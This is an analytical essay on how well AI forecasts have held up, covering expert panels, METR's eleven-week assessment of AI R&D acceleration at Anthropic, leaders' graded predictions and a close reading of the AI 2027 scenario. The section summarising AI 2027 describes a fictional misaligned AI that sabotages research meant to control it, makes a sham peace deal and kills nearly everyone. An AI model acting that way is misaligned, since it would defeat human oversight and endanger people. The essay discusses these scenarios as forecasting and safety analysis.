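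The lack of a large effect on jobs so far is also only weak evidence that AI is a normal technology. Suppose someone who holds that view gave a 95% chance of no large effect by late 2026, and someone who expects AGI by 2030 gave 85%. That outcome is only 1.1 times as probable on the first view as on the second, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Stable employment would be stronger evidence if it lasted for several years after AI became able to do most office work.

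It is too early to score forecasts of AI's effect on the economy in 2030, but most are modest. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a study in which economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public predicted growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. With moderate progress, they expected AI to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Even with rapid progress, only specialists from the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year.

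Forecasts about deals and governments have been less reliable than forecasts about products. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its yearly predictions since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With half credit for partial hits, the predictions it made through 2024 scored 75% on what AI companies and their customers would do, but 38% each on investment and geopolitics. Many of the misses had the right direction but the wrong date. The predictions don't include probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration.

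### What a few years' accuracy says about transformative AI

These misses are a good argument for moving long-range dates closer. A timeline depends on an expected path of progress, and the experts' path has been too slow from the start. By September 2026, AI had passed the FrontierMath score they expected it to reach in 2030. The panel that gave a median date of 2050 for AGI also made a forecast for METR's benchmark in the same round, and AI almost reached the forecast level before the round ended. Anyone who keeps the 2050 date needs a reason to think that later stages will be slower than the experts expected, by enough to offset the faster early ones.

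When Cotra graded her forecasts, she estimated that AI has been reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted. If the panel were wrong by the same amount, and AI kept up that pace in everything AGI requires, the 24-year wait from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to between 16 and 18 years, moving the date to between 2042 and 2044. Cotra doesn't think she should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI.

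The best argument on the other side is that people who are good at short-range forecasts have so far not shared any particular view of the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Similarly, Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later, and if anything slightly less accurate.

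One reason is that people with very different timelines can agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who expects it much later. They disagree mainly about how much we can infer from a high benchmark score about AI's ability to do real work. If both expect a score of 90% next year, that result wouldn't be evidence for either view. Measurements like Naam's could be, because Lifland should expect the length of the real tasks that AI can handle to catch up quickly with the benchmarks, while Erdil should expect a large gap to persist.

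The misses should therefore change some people's forecasts much more than others'. Someone who put AGI in 2050 because she thought AI would struggle with research mathematics until the 2040s has lost her main reason and should move her date much earlier. Someone who chose 2050 because he thinks AI will long remain unreliable at open-ended work has much less reason to change his date. Readers need to know an expert's reasons to judge how far to adjust the expert's date, and a median leaves those reasons out.

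More of the 2022 tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, their Brier scores on the question will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he hasn't, both groups will score below 0.01, regardless of how far away AGI is at that point.

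## What company insiders know, and how their predictions have fared

Employees of a leading AI company can use its new models months before the public hears of them. Senior staff also know how those models scored on internal tests, how much computing power the company plans to buy and which training methods have disappointed. This knowledge is most useful for forecasting the next few months. Insiders predicting what AI will do in 2035 have to rely mostly on the same trends and arguments as everyone else.

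Insiders have no special insight into how fast the economy will change, either. SMARTmania's *Šéf ChatGPT*, a Czech news report, describes an August 2026 interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, admitted he was wrong to expect the world to change quickly after GPT-4 came out in 2023. He now thinks the whole industry, OpenAI included, set its estimates too high. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people in the industry were right that AI would improve very fast, but that the transformation they predicted hasn't happened yet.

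### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders got their best look at this private knowledge in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave the team test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and its own forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the team didn't try the unreleased models and hadn't asked to. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records of what those models could do.

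METR's main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not in METR's assumptions about task difficulty. Brinsa reports that other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggests that the estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

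In Anthropic's own figures from April 2026, when its newest model was Claude Mythos Preview, progress had sped up 1.86 times if the fast period began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. When one model makes that much difference, the data could easily reflect a single big jump rather than a lasting change. METR was able to add three unreleased models, whose training runs ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These made a lasting change look more likely but barely moved the estimate itself, which had been 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

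METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It is much less sure of its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

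Most of the METR team concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The finding is more credible because the team had not expected it.

### How staff can feel twelve times faster

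Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number in informal Slack polls, where they voted by emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The October average was about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier for a previous model. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person's work is different from speeding up a company's.

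Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times faster at half of her work but doesn't speed up the rest, such as waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. Ten hours of work now take her five hours and 25 minutes, so she is only 1.8 times as fast overall. She could honestly report a twelvefold gain on everything she uses AI for, even if her company's progress had only about doubled.

People can also misjudge how AI affects their own speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the results of a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed.

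That trial is a poor guide to how much today's tools speed programmers up. In a February update, METR (2026) wrote that AI probably does speed them up now, but that its newer data were only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. But the trial still showed that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them at all, which is a good reason to distrust an emoji poll. In May, METR (2026) also objected to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

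### What a reader can still check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to say where redactions mattered, and it warned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

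The redactions matter most for METR's forecast. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, the most important finding for anyone predicting an intelligence explosion. Outsiders can't examine the evidence for this, and METR isn't confident in it either, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in.

In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested public data on four measures of progress across the field and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The finding makes an acceleration at Anthropic more believable, but it doesn't show that AI research assistants caused it.

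Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI coding tools, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, so the true gain is smaller if AI writes wordier code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

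Evidence from OpenAI is less favourable. Naam finds that the length of real tasks AI can handle there grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. He couldn't do the same analysis for Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it and Naam's finding could both be right.

METR's independence is easier to judge than its evidence. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it got free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Bot Mutiny lists some less reassuring facts that METR disclosed. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. And METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised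 redactions.

The best test will come when Anthropic releases the three models and anyone can run them on public benchmarks to see whether they fall on the faster trend.

### Reasons for distrust, and some replies

The most common objection to insiders' forecasts is that insiders have a financial interest in them. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and no longer works there, believes that the need to raise funds has pushed AI leaders into unrealistic promises, according to Understanding AI's *AI skeptics and AI boosters are both wrong*. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic gave METR access while preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever. News that a company's progress has doubled would probably appeal to investors.

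Anthropic's earlier statements understated its speed-up from AI, whereas a purely financial motive should have led it to exaggerate. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just under two, and the company allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

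This doesn't show that Anthropic is unbiased, because in August it had a reason to prefer a low number. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. So a company can have reasons to exaggerate its progress to investors and to play it down in a safety report. It helps to ask which of these incentives applies to a particular statement.

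Bold claims also attract attention. Marcus argues in *Promises are cheap* that the heads of technology companies have learned they can make promises without consequence, and that newspapers print these promises without mentioning conflicts of interest or past failures. This is a good reason to discount what executives tell journalists, but a weaker reason to discount their companies' technical documents, which get less publicity and which specialists will scrutinise. Sceptics also have an incentive to overstate, because calling a technology pure fantasy makes a better headline than saying it will probably arrive a few years late.

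Colleagues also see the same internal charts and influence each other, so a hundred employees who all expect AGI by 2028 provide far less evidence than a hundred people who reached that date independently. At Anthropic, though, staff disagreed about how much AI was speeding them up, which they probably wouldn't have done if the company had a party line. Bringing in outsiders such as METR also helps, as long as they can publish what they find.

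The hardest bias to remove is selection, which also affects AGI researchers in general. Imagine 1,000 qualified engineers, of whom 200 expect AGI within ten years. If 10% of those 200 join an AI company, but only 2% of the other 800 do, the company hires 20 people who expect AGI within ten years and 16 who don't. That makes 56% of its staff, compared with 20% of all the engineers, before any of them has seen anything secret. People who stop expecting AGI soon may also be more likely to leave.

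Selection can explain why insiders expect AGI earlier than outsiders do, but it can't easily explain why the same insiders change their minds. When a company's long-standing staff move their forecasts earlier after seeing a new model, they are probably reacting to something, and it is worth asking what. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how the METR report prompted many outsiders to move their forecasts earlier too.

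### Why would a company ask for regulation?

Some insiders' warnings seem to go against their own interests, which suggests that they aren't only trying to sell AI. On 12 September, while METR was working inside his company, Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Jack Clark, another co-founder, has reprinted a joint statement signed by the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others. It warns that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control, and that society may need "the option to buy time".

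A cynic would say that AI companies benefit from warning about AI. Rules that a rich company can afford to follow may keep smaller rivals out, and a slowdown that everyone agrees to would keep the leading companies ahead. Warning that a product could overpower humanity can also make the product seem very good. Altman has mocked an unnamed competitor for a "terrible sales pitch" that, in the name of safety, offers people cures and cheap goods in exchange for their autonomy. According to SMARTmania, one technology site took this as a dig at Amodei.

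Anthropic kept accelerating while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. If he was sincere, the explanation may be that each company is afraid to stop alone. The joint statement says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. But a company that called for a slowdown insincerely would also keep accelerating. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported Amodei's call. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

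These warnings still deserve somewhat more weight than promises do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of company leaders who privately expect AGI soon would say so in public, and that 75% of those who don't expect it would say so anyway. Believers are then only 1.2 times as likely as nonbelievers to make the claim. If 30% of believers would ask for their own company to be regulated, and 15% of nonbelievers would do so for tactical reasons, believers are twice as likely to make the request. The request is stronger evidence of belief because fewer people would make it insincerely. Accepting a limit that hurt their own company more than its rivals would be stronger evidence still. But this is all evidence about what leaders believe, and sincere people can be wrong about dates.

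### Famous claims, graded by their wording

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The other claims in this table come from the heads of four AI companies: Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

| Who and when | What he predicted | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
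| Musk, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | On its current trend, OpenAI's revenue would reach about $10 billion a year | Early 2025 | Missed by a few months; reached in June 2025 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 | Open, but almost impossible to fail |
| Altman, January 2025 | "We may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Doubtful in 2025; true of at least one company by mid-2026 |
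| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would be writing "90% of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed; may have come true later for Anthropic's own code |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing essentially all code in 12 months | March 2026 | Didn't happen, but he said "may" |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | Over the next five to ten years, "we'll start moving towards" AGI | 2030 to 2035 | Open |

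Amodei's 90% claim is the most instructive because people have tried so hard to defend it. He said "the code", without limiting it to any company, and Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code written anywhere. On that reading, the claim was far off. Even at Google, which builds its own AI, only half of new code was AI-generated in 2026, according to its parent company.

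A more charitable reading limits the claim to Anthropic's own code. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this version in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* seven months after the prediction. It found that AI perhaps wrote most of the company's code and that some teams had reached 90%, but the company as a whole had not. In a survey Anthropic ran in August 2025, a month before the deadline, engineers said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their tasks to AI (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). This also suggests that people were still doing much of the work.

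Redwood Research expected the milestone to take nine to 15 months instead of three to six. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its AI wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products (Benzinga, 2026). A "large majority" may or may not mean 90%, so nobody outside the company can tell exactly when the more lenient version of the prediction came true, or whether it has.

The Redwood post also estimates how much the failed prediction should hurt Amodei's reputation. It interprets his words as a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. A sceptic who had put the chance of failure at 80% would have given the actual outcome 2.3 times the probability that Amodei did. That is enough to trust the sceptic a bit more next time, but a single miss at 65% is not unusual.

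Some of the criticism relies on words that Amodei didn't use. He predicted that AI *may* be writing essentially all code in twelve months, but Fortune's picture caption and Shibu both changed "may" to "will". The hedge also deserves criticism, because a leader who says "may" without giving a probability can take credit if the prediction comes true and avoid blame if it doesn't.

Altman's claim about agents can be defended in the same way. AI Forecast Ledger marks it as missed, which is fair to the impression it gave, since the industry had promoted 2025 as the "year of agents", a label Karpathy objected to before the year ended. But agents did later materially change the output of at least one company, if an eightfold rise in lines of code at Anthropic by the second quarter of 2026 counts as material.

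People who grade forecasts can also change the wording. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who then worked for Google, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger would count his prediction as true only if AI had displaced radiologists by 2021. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023, so Hinton's advice was bad. But the number of radiologists could keep rising even if software read scans better than they do.

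Musk's claim is hard to grade for a different reason. It missed its deadline, since nobody thought AI was smarter than every person at everything by the end of 2025. Whether it has come true since then depends on what "smarter" means. OpenAI has published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, but no AI can reliably organise a party. Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that neither Musk nor Altman has defined "singularity", a word both have used to describe the present moment.

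Hassabis said that over the following five to ten years, many of the abilities AI still lacked would start to appear and we would start moving towards AGI. Headlines reported the stronger claim that human-level AI would arrive in five to ten years. His own prediction could be right even if AGI comes much later.

Aschenbrenner gave the most numbers, which makes parts of his essay easier to check. His extrapolation of OpenAI's revenue was only a few months early. He extended the same trend to predict that a single large technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI around the middle of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached that figure in July, but Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September, according to Todd. Aschenbrenner also set up an investment fund based on his view of AI, which gave him a financial reason both to get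 these predictions right and to persuade other people of them.

A list of famous claims leaves out predictions that came true without much notice. In August 2023, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model could seem like a generally well-educated person even to someone who talked to it for an hour. Many people who use chatbots today would say this has happened.

### Does Todd's rule work?

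Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. Three of the claims above can test this, though two of them only if read generously. Aschenbrenner expected the $10 billion within six to nine months, and it took 12. Altman gave agents up to 12 months, and they took roughly 15 to 18, judging by Anthropic's output. Amodei's 90% would fit if Anthropic reached it by September 2026, but if he meant all code, the 18 months have passed and the rule has failed.

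The rule is harder to apply to longer predictions, because "six becomes six to 18" could mean that the wait may be up to three times as long as the leader promised, or that it may be up to a year longer.

| Promised wait | If it can triple | If it can grow by a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 to 18 months | 6 to 18 months |
| 12 months | 12 to 36 months | 12 to 24 months |
| 5 years | 5 to 15 years | 5 to 6 years |
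| 10 years | 10 to 30 years | 10 to 11 years |

For example, Amodei said in January 2026 that the industry was six to 12 months from AI doing "most, maybe all" of software engineering from start to finish, according to AI Productivity. Taking the full 12 months, the first version of the rule gives a date between January 2027 and January 2029, and the second gives one by January 2028. For a ten-year prediction, the latest dates under the two versions are 19 years apart, so the rule is of little use for AGI dates until someone works out which version is right.

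Tripling seems the more natural reading, since projects usually run late because each step takes longer than planned, and longer projects have more steps. But we can't use six-month claims to test this, because both readings give the same answer for them.

Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress, so a promise made at the start of that period could have been seen to come true after seven months or 17, but not after 30. The slowest promises have not yet been kept, and they will raise the upper limit if they eventually are. Musk promised in 2019 that there would be a million robotaxis in 2020, and Marcus notes that he later moved the date to 2026. Anyone who had allowed him three times as long would have expected the robotaxis by about 2023 and been disappointed.

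The period was also unusual because AI progress was speeding up, which made optimistic forecasts more accurate than they would have been at the old pace. If Anthropic's pace fell back to what it was before October 2025, an improvement that now takes 18 months would take about 34 (18 × 1.9). If progress sped up further, delays would shrink and some promises might be met early.

So the rule gives a reasonable first guess for claims about what AI software will be able to do within the next year, if they are clear enough to check. It should not be applied to robots, or to jobs and economic growth, where Altman himself says the industry was too optimistic.

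## How to read a scenario such as AI 2027

Company leaders usually predict the future of AI in a sentence or two. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors spent more than a year turning their predictions into a month-by-month story, *AI 2027*. Planners call a story like this a scenario, and they have used scenarios since the 1950s, mostly for purposes other than prediction.

### Stories for rehearsal

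In the 1950s Herman Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military. He wrote stories about how a nuclear war might start and what would happen next. Nobody had fought such a war, and officials' plans relied on assumptions they had never stated. A step-by-step story made them say who would give which order, and what they would do if the enemy didn't react as they expected.

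Pierre Wack used the method at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s many oil executives assumed that supplies would keep growing and prices would stay low. Wack's team gave Shell's managers several stories, including one in which oil-producing countries held back supply and the price jumped. When the price did jump in late 1973, the managers had already thought about how to respond.

These stories generally came without probabilities, because people can prepare for an event without knowing how likely it is. A fire drill is worth holding even though the building probably won't burn down, and a plan that works in four very different scenarios is a good plan whichever of them comes closest to the truth. Problems arise when someone treats one of the stories as a prediction.

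### Why detail misleads

By the conjunction rule, the chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one alone. So each event a writer adds to a scenario lowers the probability of the whole, or leaves it unchanged. A scenario with 20 steps, each 95% likely given the ones before it, has only about a 36% chance of happening in full (0.95^20).

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed in a series of experiments that people often judge a description more likely when it has more detail. In the best-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The longer description sounds more like Linda, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank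 teller.

They also tested professionals, in an experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes in *Conjunction Fallacy*. At a forecasting congress in July 1982, 115 analysts from industry, universities and research institutes estimated the probability of one of two scenarios for 1983. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other considered a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario required an extra event.

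In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises treating the word "and" as a warning, and lowering a prediction's probability substantially each time the word adds another whole event.

The analysts have a partial defence. Each saw only one statement, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland were given a plausible cause, while the others may have failed to think of one. If so, the mistake was partly a failure of imagination, and the analysts who read about Poland gave the more sensible estimates. Kahn and Wack wrote scenarios to correct this kind of failure. A scenario can give a reader good reason to think its ending more likely by showing her a route she had overlooked, but she should never think that route more likely than the ending itself.

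Counting cases helps. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the mistake much less often when asked about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. A reader can imagine 100 ways the next five years might go and ask how many contain the ending, then how many of those also contain the theft, the treaty and the leaked memo.

Detail can mislead about dates as well. If a story has six steps, each with a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking eight, a writer who picks the most likely length for every step will have the story end after 12 months. But the chance that all six steps go quickly is only 5% (0.6⁶). The most likely outcome is two slow steps, for a total of 24 months. A comment on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) makes this point about *AI 2027*, noting that a step can take much longer than expected but its length can't fall below zero.

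Choosing the most likely event at every point also leaves out surprises. Lifland gave an example on the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan 2026, *50*). If something wild has a 3% chance each month, a writer who always picks the more likely option will never include it. Yet over two years, the chance of at least one such event is 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). Lifland said he and his co-authors tried to avoid this but probably should have included more surprises.

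### What happens in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, and Kokotajlo supplied much of the overall narrative. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy organisation, joined later that year. Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard, forecast computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team collected comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies.

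AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026, AI helps it improve its algorithms 50% faster. In February 2027 China steals the company's best model, Agent-2, and the race between the two countries tightens. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which writes code better than any person, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and by the end of the year AI is far better than people at every kind of intellectual work.

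Along the way, the AI becomes misaligned, meaning it pursues goals that conflict with what people want. Staff see signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to slow down, and the story has a separate ending for each outcome.

In the "race" ending, the company carries on developing its AI. The AI designs its successors to share its goals, robots build factories that build more robots, and the American and Chinese systems make a sham peace deal. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and it works. People survive, though a small group may hold most of the power.

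Lifland told Filan that the team added the hopeful slowdown ending partly to show what success might look like, and partly so that readers wouldn't think the team was surer of disaster than it was. Even in that ending, people are lucky to survive. The team tried to write a version in which people had much longer to solve the problem, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic.

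### Which parts were forecasts

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go, and call it impossible. They think it is still worth attempting, as it is for the US military to act out a war over Taiwan. But they also state that their goal is predictive accuracy, so readers can fairly hold them to more than Kahn or Wack. Lifland's interview shows how differently the authors regarded different parts:

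| Part of the story | How the authors saw it |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI arrives in 2027 | One of the likeliest years, but earlier than their medians |
| AI becomes misaligned | Their best guess |
| The US government gets closely involved | Their best guess |
| The particular goals that the AI adopts | A guess with perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right |
| Misaligned AI in control kills everyone | Close to 50% for many of the authors at the time; under 50% for Lifland in 2026 |

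*AI 2027* includes many small details because a concrete story needs them. Its authors would not have bet much on a protest of exactly 10,000 people in Washington or a 30% rise in the stock market in 2026. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, one of the scenario's authors put it at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning they saw only about a 20% chance of AI progressing at least that fast.

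The website also has research supplements on timelines, computing power, security, AI goals and the speed of the intelligence explosion. The date 2027 mostly didn't come from a model, although readers who see the supplements' charts beside the story may assume it did. The year was close to Kokotajlo's own median when the writing began. The timelines model came late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Lifland says that the timelines and takeoff supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning. The forecasts of computing power came early and fed directly into the story.

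### Marking the scenario against events

AI 2027's first predictions came due in mid-2025. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from that October, concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". AI 2027 had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. By the end of September, a model from Anthropic had scored 82%.

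Readers objected that the forecast had covered only four or five months, so a delay of a month or more was a large error. They also pointed out that the 82% came from letting the model make several attempts in parallel. The AI Futures Project later graded its forecast more harshly, measuring from a starting score of 72% and counting 74.5% as the best result by the deadline. By that method, the score had risen by only about a fifth of the predicted gain (2.5 points out of 13).

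In February 2026 the group graded all its numerical predictions for 2025 and reported that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, something the authors expected after 13 months would take 20. They could have reported quite different figures from the same data:

| What the graders count | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| Averages over categories of prediction | 58–66% |
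| Mean of the individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of the individual predictions | 84% |
| Length of coding tasks, against the graph first published | 66% |
| Length of coding tasks, against a typical run of the model | 104% |

Counting all 15 individual predictions equally gives a better grade than averaging by category, because seven of them were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The group sensibly preferred to average by category, which lowered the group's own grade, because its main uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The two figures for coding tasks differ because the graph on the website contained an error.

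One of the worst results was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project had come to believe that AI 2027 overestimated the speed-up at the start of the story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI 2027 predicted a rise from 1.3 times to 1.5, and the actual rise was from 1.1 to 1.3. The speed-up would have grown by as much as predicted, but comparing the final figure with the original starting point of 1.3 would show no progress. The AI Futures Project has said that this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

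Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to 70–90% in August, but they also changed the list of predictions they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly gone well. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from changing the list without grading the same predictions at both dates.

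The update also reports clear misses. Public concern about AI had not grown as predicted, according to the survey the authors had chosen. In the story's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI research into one national effort, and the authors acknowledge that this doesn't seem to have happened. They did better on how far China's best models trail America's. The story puts the gap at about six months, and one index suggested four.

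An independent tracker follows 53 of the predictions in AI 2027. In 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. So 27 of the 53, or 51%, were at least on track. Leaving out the nine that can't be tested yet raises the share to 61%, and leaving out the "emerging" ones as well raises it to 87%. A supporter could accurately quote 87% and a critic 51%, because the share depends on which predictions are counted.

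According to the tracker, advances in what AI can do mostly came later than the scenario predicted, while some developments in security and government came earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had contributed its own, later dates to the scenario's timelines model, reports something similar in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). In the story, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and in January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that had come from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model.

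Other parallels are looser. In the story's chapter for May 2027, OpenBrain's project sidelines or fires some "AI safety sympathizers". FutureSearch compares this with February 2026, when the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A judge later blocked the decision. A strict grader could count this parallel as a miss, because the leading company in the story stays on good terms with the government. FutureSearch admits it can't measure how many of a story's details were right, or how close they came. Despite the parallels it found, it moved its forecast for superhuman coders by only one year.

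The same problem affects the evidence AI 2027 gives that its method works. It cites a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that correctly predicted restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, among other things. AI 2027 acknowledges that the earlier scenario also got many things wrong, but a list of correct predictions can't show how often its predictions failed.

### Has the disputed part been tested?

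In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their forecast through 2026 was much better grounded than the rest, because it relied heavily on extending existing trends in a straight line. The controversial claim is that AI will then speed up its own development so much that it goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything within a year. Even they thought this step could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

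Many people who reject that claim expected similar progress in 2025 and 2026. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* doubted that even a hardened sceptic would have been much further off about 2025. Accurate predictions so far should therefore count as only weak evidence for the claim.

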